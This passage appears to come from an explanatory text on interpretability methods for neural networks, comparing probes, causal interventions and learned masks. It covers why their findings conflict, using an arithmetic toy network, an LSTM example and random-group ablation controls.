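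Probes conflict with the other two families mainly when a network contains information it doesn't use, or when the probe computes that information from something else. The clearest case is b² in the arithmetic network. The network needed *b*, and a probe could compute b² from that. Erasing b² to test whether the network used it also gave the wrong answer, because the erasure removed *b* too. An intervention can settle such a conflict only if it changes one variable without damaging the others.

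Interventions and masks both measure the output, so their results conflict for other reasons. When parts of a network are redundant, removing one can look harmless, and a mask can leave out parts that the network normally uses. Results also depend on what is overwritten and when. For example, the LSTM's mask selected different units at the subject than over the whole sentence. In the benchmark, the training objective also affects the result. Training a mask to maximise the gap between two answers favours leaving out parts that oppose the right one, but ablating those parts would show that they affect the model.

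When a probe finds a concept in a neuron but removing that neuron changes nothing, a researcher can remove it together with other neurons that encode the same concept. In the toy network, removing A has an effect once B is gone, but removing C never does. Removing a large group of neurons can damage a model for unrelated reasons, so this test needs a control. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, compared their groups of units with 1,000 random groups of the same size.
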